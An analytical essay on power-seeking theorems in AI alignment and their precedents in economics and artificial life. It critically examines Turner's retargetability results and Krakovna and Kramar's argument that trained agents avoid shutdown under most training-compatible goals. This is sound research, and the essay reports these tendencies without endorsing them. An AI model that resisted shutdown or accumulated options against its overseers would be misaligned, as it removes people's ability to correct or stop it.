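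The more favourable reading starts from the fact that the conditions are stronger than the conclusion. Suppose that Pac-Man goes left only when the ghost, cherry and apple are worth 10, 5 and 0, or 0, 10 and 5. He then goes right for the other four orderings of these values, a ratio of two to one. But only the three permutations that swap two objects' values turn both left-favouring goals into right-favouring ones, and any two of those swaps have a result in common, so condition 3 fails for n = 2. The two-to-one ratio therefore holds even though the procedure is not retargetable with that strength.

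More importantly in the theorem's favour, we can often check its conditions without working out what the procedure does. We don't need to compute a satisficer's choices for every utility function if we know that it ignores labels. The conditions also exclude some procedures, such as DQN in the first room. Turner has suggested that systems trained to imitate people are another exception, because they are biased towards the behaviour they were shown. Experimenters could also test retargetability in a simulator by changing the reward, training again and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

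The sceptical reading seems right about theorem 3.6 itself, which is a short counting lemma. The substantive results are the proofs that particular procedures meet its conditions. Such proofs exist for rules based on expected utility and for a five-action learner, but not for any large neural network.

### Sets of goals that are not closed under permutation

Simple retargetability assumes that Θ, the set of possible goals, is closed under permutation, so every permuted version of a goal in Θ is also in Θ. Definition 3.5 drops this assumption and counts only the permuted versions that belong to Θ, called the "orbit inside Θ".

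The result can then go either way. Suppose we know that Pac-Man's designers would choose one of only three goals, where the values of the ghost, cherry and apple are 10, 5 and 0, or 10, 0 and 5, or 5, 10 and 0. Left wins by two to one. Swapping the ghost with the cherry turns the first goal into the third, but it turns the second into one that the designers would never choose, so condition 2 fails. If we knew instead that they would never make the ghost the best ending, right would win by default. Full closure is not necessary, since it is enough that the particular permutations used in the proof never lead out of Θ. (The no free lunch theorems about search algorithms also depend on closure under permutation.)

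Turner himself has called it unrealistic to assume that the set of goals people might specify is closed under permutation. Designers reward things they can observe, such as eating dots in Pac-Man or scoring a touchdown in football. Nobody would write down most permutations of such a goal, because they would give a high reward to one state and a low reward to a nearly identical one, with no simple rule behind the difference.

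His remedy is to permute feature weights instead of state rewards. In one of his examples, an agent can go left to two final states, both marked with a triangle, or right to three, which include a circle and a star. If each state has its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that right is optimal at least as often as left. If the reward depends only on the shape, there are three weights to permute. Right is then optimal for at least two thirds of the arrangements, so the restriction to realistic goals strengthens the tendency in this example.

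Other features weaken or destroy it. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there are two weights and the split is even, however many states a living agent could reach. In another example, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, going left ends at (−1, −1), and going right ends at (1, 1). With weights of −1 and −2, left scores 3 and right scores −3. Swapping the weights changes neither score, so left wins across the whole orbit.

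Turner also considers goals that score an agent's entire history. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, and going left first kills it. If the goal scores both actions and observations, two possible histories begin with left and two with right, so neither direction has an advantage. If it scores only observations, the two histories that begin with left become identical, because a dead agent observes the same thing whichever direction it chooses. Right then has a two-to-one advantage. The tendency to stay alive appears in this example only because the goal doesn't score actions.

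Turner believes that real methods of specifying goals are expressive enough for the theorems to apply in the situations that matter. He gives reasons but no proof, and his own examples show that whether the theorems apply depends heavily on the choice of features.

### Goals that fit the training data

Training narrows the set of possible goals further, since a trained agent is unlikely to have a goal that conflicts with everything it learned to do. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply theorem 3.6 to the goals that remain. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the agent's actions in training were the best ones. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour in training fits both the goal of reaching the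 coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. In a later test with the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The agent now arrives in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others do not. From there, it cannot reach any state it saw in training. Rewards are never negative, and the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once. This setting is less favourable to shutdown than that of the 2021 theorem, in which an agent could stay in shutdown and collect the reward at every step.

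The permutations swap the reward of shutdown with that of a recurrent state, meaning one the agent can keep returning to. Let v be the number of visits the agent can make to the recurrent state, with later visits discounted. The proof requires v to be greater than 1, which is always the case if the agent is patient enough. For example, if the agent needs ten steps to reach the state and then stays there, v is about 3.9 at a discount rate of 0.9 and about 0.004 at a rate of 0.5.

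If shutdown is strictly the best choice, then s is greater than vr, and so also greater than r. After the swap, shutdown yields only r, while the recurrent state yields at least vs, which is more, so the agent avoids shutdown. With n such recurrent states there are n separate swaps, and Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, or at least 90% when there are nine such states.

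The swaps are legitimate only if they never produce a goal that conflicts with training. Krakovna and Kramar argue that this holds because the swaps change only the rewards of states that the agent never visited. Their argument also requires that no untried action during training would have led to one of those states. Otherwise, a high enough reward there could make the agent's behaviour in training a mistake under the permuted goal, which would then conflict with training.

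They assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, which lets them turn a share of goals into a probability. No uniform distribution exists over rewards that can be arbitrarily large, so the assumption is better read as an exchangeable prior over the rewards of the unseen states. That is a strong assumption, and CoinRun gives some reason to doubt it. The agent there followed a simple rule that had worked in training, rather than behaving as if the rewards of unseen states had been shuffled.

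The paper lists its assumptions and calls for work that relaxes them. Besides the random draw, these include that the agent learns a goal at all, that it is patient, and that the new situation has no overlap with training. Tarsney argues that results which rest on substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to instrumental convergence, since Bostrom's thesis is supposed to cover a wide range of both. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that both this result and the 2022 theorem concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that a further argument is needed to show that an agent would try to gain power over people.

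## Economics: the value of flexibility and the measurement of freedom

Economists have studied the value of keeping options open since at least the 1960s. Some asked when to delay an irreversible decision, and reached a conclusion similar to that of the power-seeking theorems. Others asked how much freedom a set of options gives the person choosing from it, and their work contains a symmetry argument that is closer to the theorems' proof.

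### Waiting before an irreversible decision

The standard argument for delaying irreversible decisions comes from two articles. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) is about protecting natural areas, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) is about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both show that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

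Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version, which has two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it wild. Developing now settles both periods. If the planner waits, the uncertainty about future benefits disappears before the second period, and they can choose again. Let D be the second-period benefit of developed land and W that of wild land. Then

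option value = average of max(D, W) − max(average of D, average of W).

This is never negative, because a planner who learns the true values can always ignore them and do what they would have done anyway.

Suppose that in the second period a road will be worth 50. The forest in its way will be worth 100 if it contains a valuable drug, which has a probability of 1/4, and nothing otherwise. A planner who won't learn whether the drug exists compares 50 with an average of 25 and plans to build the road. A planner who will find out by the second period can keep the forest if the drug exists and build the road if it doesn't, which is worth 1/4 × 100 + 3/4 × 50 = 62.5 on average. The option value is the difference between 62.5 and 50, which is 12.5. Building now makes sense only if the road is worth at least 12.5 more than the forest in the first period.

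Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, worked through a more realistic but still partly hypothetical case. A perennial wild relative of corn grows in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit, and an expected future benefit from preservation of $0.763 billion. The expected future benefit of development was about four times as high, at $3.111 billion. The option value still came to $0.328 billion, so development was justified only if it was worth at least that much more than preservation in the present. The calculation also assumes that the planner learns from research on the plants and would learn nothing extra by developing the land.

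All these figures depend on a probability distribution over future values. The option value is at least zero under any distribution, but the planner needs to know its size. In the forest example, it falls from 12.5 to 0.5 if the chance of a drug is 1%, and to zero if the drug is certain to exist. Bouglet and Vergnaud, in *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities*, rebuilt the theory without probabilities or counting, for an agent who knows nothing about the likelihoods and chooses the action with the best worst case.

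Fisher also showed that the environmental argument is formally equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 theory of business investment, in which a firm delays building a factory until it knows the price of its product. In both cases the option to wait has value only because the decision-maker will learn something.

The 2021 theorem does not require any learning, since Pac-Man already knows what he wants. If he wants the cherry most, a right-hand path that leads only to the cherry is as good as one that also leads to the apple, so the extra option has no value for him. Under most permuted goals, the best ending is on the right, so he goes right. Option value is a reason for one uncertain agent to keep its options open, whereas the theorem is about what many agents would do if each were certain of its goal.

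### Uncertain tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, inferred a person's uncertainty from their choices. The person first chooses a menu (a set of options) and later picks one item from it. Someone who books a restaurant for next week and is sure to want fish gains nothing if the restaurant also serves steak, but someone less sure may prefer a menu with both dishes to a menu with either alone.

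Kreps assumed that a person can rank all menus and that the ranking has two properties. A menu is at least as good as any part of it. And if adding an item to a menu makes it no better, adding the same item to a larger menu that includes the first one makes that no better either. He proved that any such ranking of finite menus has the form

V(menu) = sum over possible tastes s of [the highest U(x, s) among items x in the menu],

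where U(x, s) is the value of item x to someone with taste s. The person chooses menus as if they had a list of tastes they might turn out to have, and expected to pick the best item once they knew.

For example, suppose the list has two tastes. Under one, fish is worth 2 and steak is worth 0. Under the other, fish is worth 0 and steak is worth 1. The fish menu scores 2, the steak menu scores 1, and the menu with both dishes scores 3.

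This theorem doesn't assume any probabilities, and it is not clear that we can derive any from it. The scores of 2 and 1 could mean that the two tastes are equally likely but fish matters twice as much to the person who wants it. They could also mean that wanting fish is twice as likely and both matter equally. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) describes this as a general limitation of such formulas, which cannot separate what people may want from how likely they think they are to want it. Sadowski's solution lets choices among menus also depend on outside information.

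In Kreps's model, very different lists of tastes can produce the same ranking of menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, made the set of tastes essentially unique by letting menus contain lotteries and requiring each future taste to rank lotteries by expected utility. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, such as a dieter who would rather not see the desserts.

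### The same formula in POWER

POWER has the same form: it is the average over reward functions of the best reward obtainable from a state. The items on the menu are the policies available from that state, and the tastes are the reward functions. The formula differs only in that POWER weights each taste by a probability and can average over infinitely many tastes.

The version with lotteries matches even more closely. Turner and colleagues take a policy's visit distribution, subtract the starting state and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ. The resulting vector has nonnegative entries that sum to 1, so it is a lottery over states, and its score is the lottery's expected reward. A state's POWER is therefore the average value of a menu of lotteries to someone who will know their own tastes before choosing.

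If rewards are independent and drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a menu of one certain outcome has an average value of 1/2. For two outcomes, the chance that both are worth at most x is x², so the value of the better one has density 2x, and its average is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. These two averages are the POWER of the ghost state and of the junction, respectively. A menu of k outcomes has an average value of k/(k + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20.

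We can also use the six permuted goals from the Pac-Man table as the list of tastes in Kreps's formula. The ghost alone then scores 10 + 10 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 0 = 30. The cherry and the apple together score 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 50, and all three endings score 60. Any other single ending also scores 30, and any other pair scores 50, because the list contains every arrangement of the three values.

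Kreps's formula is therefore a clear precedent for POWER, although its interpretation differs. Kreps models one person who does not yet know which tastes they will have, and he infers the possible tastes from that person's choices. Turner and colleagues choose the distribution over reward functions themselves, and each reward function can belong to a different agent.

He is less of a precedent for counting goals, because a sum lets one strong taste outweigh several weak ones. If an item is worth 10 under one taste and 0 under two others, and a rival is worth 0, 1 and 1, the first item has the higher sum, 10 to 2, even though the rival would win a vote by two to one.

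A preference for flexibility also doesn't determine Pac-Man's choice. It ranks a menu at least as high as any of its subsets, but the ghost is not in the menu of cherry and apple. Comparing the ghost with that menu requires some reason to treat the ghost like one of the fruits.

### Ranking sets by the number of options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, made this an axiom. They wanted to compare sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer, whatever the person choosing may want. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives their three axioms and a short proof. The axioms are:

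1. Anonymity: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they compare.

The only ranking that satisfies all three conditions ranks sets by the number of options they contain. For example, {a} and {c} offer equal freedom by anonymity, and adding b to both shows that {a, b} and {b, c} do too. Similarly, {b} and {d} offer equal freedom by anonymity, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} and {c, d} do too. So {a, b} and {c, d} offer equal freedom, and the same method works for any two sets of equal size.

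When two sets differ in size, the larger one offers more freedom. For example, {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}. Adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}, which offers as much as {d, e}. In general, if A is larger than B, A has a subset the same size as B. That subset offers as much freedom as B, and A offers more than the subset.

Pattanaik and Xu called the result a "naive principle", although they found each of the axioms plausible. Foster looked for the axiom responsible by weakening the others. If the axioms require only that a second option not reduce freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all sets offer equal freedom. If we also drop the part of independence that concerns removing options, the possible rankings are those that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. Under a limit of two, a choice of two jobs offers as much freedom as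 a choice of two hundred. All these rankings still depend only on the number of options, and Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom.

### Symmetry between options and symmetry between goals

Anonymity is a symmetry assumption in the strict sense. Foster writes each set as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each option in the set. Foster then restates the full version of the axiom as a rule that permuting the list never changes the amount of freedom. Turner and colleagues apply the same kind of permutation to lists of rewards.

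The proofs also share two steps. Pattanaik and Xu's proof matches the smaller set with an equally large part of the larger one, then uses the fact that a part cannot offer more than the whole. In the 2021 proof, the part is a relabelled copy of the smaller option set, and the comparison is between the best scores in each set.

The symmetry concerns different things in the two arguments. Pattanaik and Xu assume that Pac-Man is as free when limited to the ghost as when limited to the cherry. Turner and colleagues prove that the ghost and the cherry get equally many votes in each orbit, without assuming that the two are equal in any respect.

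The two approaches nevertheless lead to the same ranking of simple menus. Suppose we rank two menus, A and B, by the votes in each orbit. If all the rewards are different, the best option in either menu is equally often each of the options. It favours A when only A contains it, B when only B contains it, and neither when both do. The votes are therefore in the ratio

(number of options only in A) : (number of options only in B),

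and A wins exactly when it has more options in total. Repeated rewards can produce ties but cannot reverse the result, by the same swapping argument as before. For the fruits against the ghost, the ratio is the familiar two to one. Counting permuted goals thus gives Pattanaik and Xu's rule without their axioms, although this holds only where the agent can choose any option with certainty. Coin flips and shared corridors need the more general theorem.

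Kenneth Arrow came close to this in 1995. According to Foster, he gave a probability to each utility function a person might have, and ranked sets by the average utility of their best option. If all orderings of the options are possible and equally likely, this can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count. The scores of 30, 50 and 60 above are an example. Arrow's method combines Kreps's formula with a symmetric distribution over goals, which makes it essentially POWER under an exchangeable prior, and it predates POWER by about 25 years. But it averages over goals instead of pairing them, and it measures freedom without predicting what anyone will do.

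### Preferences that a reasonable person might have

The counting rule has the obvious problem that it ignores how good the options are. Foster illustrates this with an example based on Amartya Sen's work. One set contains three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another contains three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Under the counting rule, both sets offer the same freedom, and adding a fourth terrible option to the second would make it the freer of the two.

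Later authors responded by bringing preferences back in, including preferences the person might not actually have. Jones and Sugden had already suggested in 1982 that an option matters if someone might reasonably choose it. Pattanaik and Xu took up this idea in 1998, judging sets by all the preferences that a reasonable person in the chooser's position might have. If no reasonable person would ever pick the dismal option over the great one, adding the dismal option to a set that contains the great one should not count as more freedom.

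*Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster 2010, written in 1993) ranks sets of options using any given collection of possible preferences. Set A offers at least as much "effective freedom" as set B if, under every preference in the collection, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. The ranking needs no probabilities but requires unanimity across the collection, whereas almost stochastic dominance, another idea from economics, gets results by excluding extreme preferences.

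One of Foster's examples concerns Kamala, who on some nights wants a film with as much dancing and as little fighting as possible, and on others the reverse. Four films, w, x, y and z, run from the most dancing to the most fighting, so her two preferences rank them in opposite orders. Although the pairs are equal by a simple count, w and z offer more effective freedom than x and y because they include her favourite film for either mood.

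The outcome depends on which preferences are in the collection. With only one preference, only the best option matters. With every possible preference, A offers at least as much effective freedom as B only if A contains all of B, so the ranking cannot compare the ghost with the two fruits. Foster also describes a way to complete the ranking by counting all the options, available or not, that a set can match under every preference. The pair w and z can match all four films, while the pair x and y can match only itself. With every possible preference, each set can match only its own members, which gives Pattanaik and Xu's rule again.

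This is much the same issue as whether a set of goals is closed under permutation. The set of all possible preferences is closed, and it leads to counting options. A set in which "great" is always preferred to "dismal" is not closed, since swapping the two produces a preference that no reasonable person has. One great option is then preferred to any number of dismal ones. Turner's concern that designers would never write down most permuted goals is a version of the objection economists raised in the 1990s to counting options. They mostly concluded that the number of options matters only in combination with a view about which preferences are worth considering.

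### Turnpike theory

The related-work section of the 2021 paper mentions none of this literature. Its one example from economics is turnpike theory, for which it cites a 1976 article by McKenzie. The theory is named after the American toll motorway. A driver travelling between two distant towns usually does best to take the motorway for most of the journey, even if it is slightly out of the way at both ends. Similarly, in many models of economic growth, the best long-run plan keeps the economy close to one particular path most of the time, wherever the economy starts.

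Some versions, in which planners differ only in the mix of goods they want at the end, look a little like instrumental convergence. Suppose one mix of capital goods grows by 5% a year and another by 3%. After 50 years, the faster mix is about 11.5 times its original size and the slower one about 4.4 times. A planner who wants the slower mix in the end could build up the faster one, lose half of it when converting, and still have more. Planners with different final aims would therefore spend the middle decades in much the same way.

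The parallel is weak because plans with different final aims approach the turnpike for its faster growth, not because it leaves more outcomes reachable. This is closer to Omohundro's claim that resources are useful for almost any goal than to the 2021 theorem. Turnpike results also hold for every final aim that meets their assumptions, so there is no majority to count, and their proofs use the structure of production rather than permutations of goals. Other versions fix the objective and vary only the starting stocks.

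### The four features applied

| Work | Varies the goal | Needs no distribution over goals | Pairs permuted goals | Concludes how agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow and Fisher; Henry | No | No | No | Yes, for one agent |
| Kreps | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Pattanaik and Xu, 1990 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Arrow, 1995 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Foster | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Turnpike theory | In some versions | Yes | No | Yes |

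Some of these entries are debatable. Kreps needs no distribution as an input, but the weights his formula gives to tastes mix probability with strength of feeling. His theorem is about choices between menus, but it assumes rather than derives that people like larger menus. Pattanaik and Xu need no distribution over goals, but only because their axioms do not mention goals.

The option-value articles anticipate the advice to keep options open, and Kreps and Arrow anticipate POWER. Pattanaik and Xu come closest to the permutation-counting argument, since they permute outcomes and fit the smaller set inside the larger one. By 1995 economists had both this technique and a way of evaluating menus across many possible goals. For simple menus, it takes only a few lines to combine the two and count how many permuted goals favor each menu, but none of these works appears to do it.

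## Economics: results for most preferences or most decision rules

The 2022 paper showed that agents can tend to keep their options open without choosing well. The economist Gary Becker had made a similar point about consumers in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), arguing that households buy less of a good when it becomes relatively more expensive, even if they choose at random or out of habit. His article seems the likeliest precedent in economics for the idea that options shape behaviour whatever the decision rule.

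### Households that choose at random

In the standard theory of demand, a household's income and the prices it faces determine what it can afford, which Becker calls its opportunity set. The household picks the bundle it likes best. The theory's main testable prediction is that people buy less of a good when its price rises, provided their income rises enough to make up for the lost purchasing power.

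Becker assumed that households choose a bundle at random instead of choosing the best one. Suppose a household spends 100 on two goods, x and y, which both cost 1, and every way of dividing the money is equally likely. It buys between 0 and 100 units of x, and 50 on average. If the price of x doubles, the old average bundle of 50 units of each good costs 150, so we raise the household's income to 150. It can now buy at most 75 units of x, so the average for x falls from 50 to 37.5, while the average for y rises from 50 to 75.

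This household has no preferences. The average amount of x bought falls because the bundles with the most x are no longer affordable, while some bundles with more y have become affordable. But an individual household that chooses afresh after the price change has a 37.5% chance of buying more x than before. These exceptions largely average out across thousands of independent households, so Becker's claim is mainly about markets.

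The result does not depend on a uniform distribution. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, proved it for any distribution of the share of income spent on x, as long as the mean share is strictly between 0 and 1. The average amount bought is

mean share × income / price of x.

With a mean share of 1/2, this gives the 50 and 37.5 above. With a mean share of 90%, the average bundle is 90 units of x and 10 of y, income has to rise to 190, and the average amount of x falls from 90 to 85.5.

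The formula assumes that the price does not affect the mean share. Some decision rules violate this assumption and break the law of demand. For example, if higher prices attracted people, and the mean share rose from 1/2 to 3/4 when the price rose by 25%, households would buy 90 units of x on average, up from 75.

Becker's other extreme is the inert household, which buys what it bought last time whenever it can. Suppose such households start evenly spread along the old budget line. After the price change, those that bought 50 units of x or fewer can still afford their old bundles, and they keep buying 25 units on average. The other half had been buying 75 on average and have to change what they buy. If they move to the middle of the new budget line, the average over all households falls from 50 to 31.25.

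But habit doesn't determine what the displaced households buy, and Becker claimed only that they would probably buy less x. In this example the overall average cannot rise, because nobody can afford more than 75 units. After a price rise of only 10%, households could afford up to about 95 units, and the average would rise if all the displaced households bought that much.

Becker extended the argument to mixtures of habit and impulse and to households that waste part of their income. If every affordable bundle is equally likely, including those that leave money unspent, the average amount of x falls from 33.3 to 25. He also applied the argument to firms, which face a limit similar to a household's budget because they cannot make losses forever. He concluded that falling demand at higher prices, usually taken as evidence that consumers are rational, is equally good evidence that they are irrational.

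Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations*, concludes that if Becker's argument is right, it hardly matters how individuals make decisions, and economists should attribute market regularities to institutional constraints. He thinks this conclusion would have horrified Becker.

### Traders that bid at random

Becker took prices as given. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) reports that the economist Israel Kirzner accepted that random consumers would respond to changing prices, but objected that Becker had not explained where the prices came from. Kirzner thought that explaining them required purposeful people who revise their plans when they fail.

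Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, simulated how prices form when computer programs making random offers replace human traders. They used a double auction, in which buyers make bids, sellers name asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid and an asking price cross. In one version, no program could trade at a loss, so buyers bid between zero and the value of the good to them, and sellers asked for at least their cost. Another version did not have this restriction.

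Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, which is the total gain from trade as a percentage of the largest possible gain. With the restriction, efficiency was close to 100%. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

For example, suppose two buyers value a good at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 2 and 8. The largest possible total gain is 8, which requires the first buyer to buy from the cheaper seller and the other two not to trade. If nobody can trade at a loss, and trading continues until no more trades are possible, the only other outcome is that the first buyer buys from the expensive seller and the second from the cheaper one, for a total gain of 2 + 4 = 6. Efficiency is therefore at least 75%, however the traders choose their offers. If losses are possible and everybody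 trades, the total gain is always 6.

Each program draws its bids or asking prices from a uniform distribution over its permitted range, and the simulations average over these draws. They do not vary the traders' goals. Each trader's value or cost is fixed, and the programs do not pursue any goal when making offers.

It is debatable whether these traders have no intelligence at all. A person with 20 in their pocket can pay 12 for something they value at 10. A program that cannot do this has some self-interest built in, so "budget constraint" is a slightly misleading name for the restriction.

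The rules of the simulated market also matter. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the results and finds that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about resampling, in which traders draw new random offers as the session goes on. The example with two buyers needs something similar, since many worthwhile trades would never happen if each trader could make only one offer.

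Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, found that the result also holds in an economy with two goods. But it does not cover every feature of markets. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, reports that some important market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence, while others are sensitive to it.

### Does retargetability restate Becker?

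The best argument that it does compares two versions of Pac-Man. The first behaves like one of Becker's random households and chooses the ghost, the cherry and the apple with equal probability, so he survives with probability 2/3. The second always picks his favourite ending. Averaged over the six permutations of his goal, he also survives 2/3 of the time, because he picks each ending under two of the six.

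The same average holds for satisficing and every other decision rule that depends only on utilities, because each ending is chosen equally often across all permutations. Someone who considered all six goals equally likely would therefore make the same forecast for agents using any of these rules as for Becker's household. On this view, retargetability (the property that permuting the goal can change the choice) is a condition under which Becker's principle holds, meaning that the options determine the average behaviour and the decision rule makes no difference.

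However, a machine can have a low average probability of picking an option even if most of its settings favour that option. Suppose a machine has five settings, and it picks the ghost with probability 0.51 at three of them and 0.05 at the other two. On average it picks the ghost only about a third of the time, but at three of the five settings it is more likely than not to pick the ghost. To rule out such cases, Turner and Tadepalli need to match each parameter that favours the smaller set with others that favour the larger set. Becker's argument has no such step, and his random households have no goals to permute.

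The two arguments also differ in what they vary. Becker changes what households can afford and asks how the average purchase moves, while Turner and Tadepalli keep the options fixed and change the parameter. Becker's inert households, which buy out of habit, therefore change their behaviour when their old bundles become unaffordable. A Pac-Man who always goes left is not retargetable, and he would still go left if there were a hundred fruits on the right, because adding fruits leaves the option on the left, the ghost, available.

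Another difficulty is that Becker's argument depends on what the agent chooses between. An article on Econlib describes a pedestrian who meets a mugger and can open their wallet or keep walking. A pedestrian who chooses at random is no more likely to open the wallet when the mugger is there, because the mugger changes the consequences of the two actions but not the actions themselves. Similarly, a Pac-Man who tosses a coin at the fork goes left half the time, however many fruits are on the right.

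Turner and Tadepalli's random agent picks a final outcome and then acts to reach it. They compare this with driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. This distinction hardly arises in Becker's model, where a household can buy any bundle it can afford, but an agent in a maze needs some skill to reach the outcome it has picked.

The differences between Becker's article and the 2022 paper seem more important than the resemblance. Becker anticipated the thesis that a set of options can produce similar behaviour under very different decision rules, and his article would have belonged in the paper's section on prior work. But his argument does not prove the paper's main theorem. He analysed only simple models of habit and impulse, and left general conditions such as retargetability for others to find. He wrote that much more work was needed to formulate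 other kinds of irrational behaviour and find their implications.

### What "most" investors prefer

Some economists keep the assumption that people maximise expected utility and study what most of them would choose. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, start with a choice between one dollar for certain and a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. Almost everyone would take the gamble, but an investor who had no use for more than one dollar would refuse it, because it gives them a dollar's worth of utility only 99% of the time.

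Because of this investor, the gamble does not have first-degree stochastic dominance over the certain dollar, which is the standard criterion for a choice that everyone who likes money would accept. Let F(t) be the probability that the gamble pays t or less, and G(t) the same probability for the certain dollar. The gamble dominates if F(t) is never higher than G(t) and is sometimes lower. It fails this test between zero and one dollar, where F is 0.01 and G is 0.

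Leshno and Levy get around the problem by excluding "extreme" utility functions. They choose a number ε between 0 and 1/2 and keep only those increasing utility functions for which

highest marginal utility ≤ (1/ε − 1) × lowest marginal utility,

where marginal utility is the value of a little more money. They then say that the gamble almost dominates the dollar if

area where F is above G ≤ ε × total area between F and G.

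By their first theorem, this condition holds exactly when every remaining utility function ranks the gamble at least as high as the dollar. In the example, the area where F is above G is 0.01 and the total area is about 990,000, so an ε of about one in 99 million is enough. The gamble is then at least as good as the dollar for everyone whose most valuable dollar is worth no more than about 99 million times their least valuable one.

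Leshno and Levy apply almost dominance to the debate over whether people should hold more shares when they invest for longer. In their example, shares do not dominate bonds for all investors at any horizon. But the ε needed for almost dominance shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, so fewer utility functions have to be excluded.

Leshno and Levy use "most" to mean everyone whose utility function their rule does not exclude, and they require all of these people to agree. They do not count utility functions or put a probability distribution on them; the only probabilities are those of the payoffs. The choice of ε is subjective, although they suggest setting it by experiment, for example at the level where 95% of subjects choose the dominant option. The rule can exclude utility functions that economists often use. If payoffs can be arbitrarily close to zero, it excludes logarithmic utility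 for every ε.

Counting permutations gives a different answer for the same gamble. Suppose the three payoffs of nothing, one dollar and a million dollars have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 in some order. The gamble is better in three of the six arrangements, and the certain dollar is better in the other three. Other sets of utilities can favor either choice, so neither is better for "most" goals in the orbit sense. The answer differs because five of the six arrangements describe people who would sometimes rather have less money. Leshno and Levy exclude such people from the start, so their set of utility functions is not closed under permutation.

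Later researchers changed the technical details but kept this meaning of "most". *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to Leshno and Levy's corresponding theorem for risk-averse investors and corrects the definition. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes another criterion that also excludes extremely risk-averse utility functions.

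### Comparison with the 2021 argument

| | Becker | Gode and Sunder | Leshno and Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the result | Average over choices | Average over bids and asking prices | All utility functions that are not extreme |
| Varies the goal, with the situation fixed | No | No | Yes |
| Needs no distribution over goals | Yes, but random choices need one | Yes, but random offers need one | Yes |
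| Pairs permuted goals | No | No | No |
| Concludes how agents choose | Yes, on average | Only for the market as a whole | Yes, for the investors who remain |

Becker's model and Gode and Sunder's model avoid a distribution over goals only because their random agents do not act on goals. Leshno and Levy's argument shares the most features with the 2021 argument by Turner and colleagues. However, Leshno and Levy exclude the goals that would contradict their result, while Turner and colleagues keep and count every goal in the orbit.

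## Artificial life: empowerment and counting arguments in evolution

Leshno and Levy ignored some goals so that the rest would agree. Researchers in artificial life, who study simulated organisms and agents, went further and measured an agent's options without using any goals. Their measure, empowerment, is the one most similar to POWER outside economics. Some evolutionary theorists also use a counting argument, concluding that the more genetic sequences produce a form, the more likely that form is to evolve.

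### Empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted one measure that could guide any organism or robot, so that designers would not need a new utility function for every task. They noticed that money, status among chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves a player can make) all let their owner do more things. They advised an agent that doesn't know what to do: "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

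To put a number on this, they used the theory of communication. Suppose an agent tries to send a message to its own future self, who sees only what the agent's sensor shows n steps later. If all sequences of actions lead to the same sensor reading, no message gets through. If the agent can reliably bring about either of two readings, it can send one bit. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

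empowerment = maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A at random,

where A is the sequence of n actions, S is the later sensor reading, and I(A; S) is the average number of bits that S carries about A.

In a deterministic world, A determines S, so I(A; S) equals the uncertainty about S before anyone reads the sensor. This uncertainty is greatest when the agent makes all reachable readings equally likely. With k distinguishable readings, its maximum is log₂ k bits, which is 0 bits for one reading, 1 bit for two and about 9 bits for 500. In the Pac-Man example, the junction on the right has 1 bit of empowerment and the ghost has 0. If a coin flip decided between the cherry and the apple, the junction would also have 0 bits, because Pac-Man's actions would not affect the outcome.

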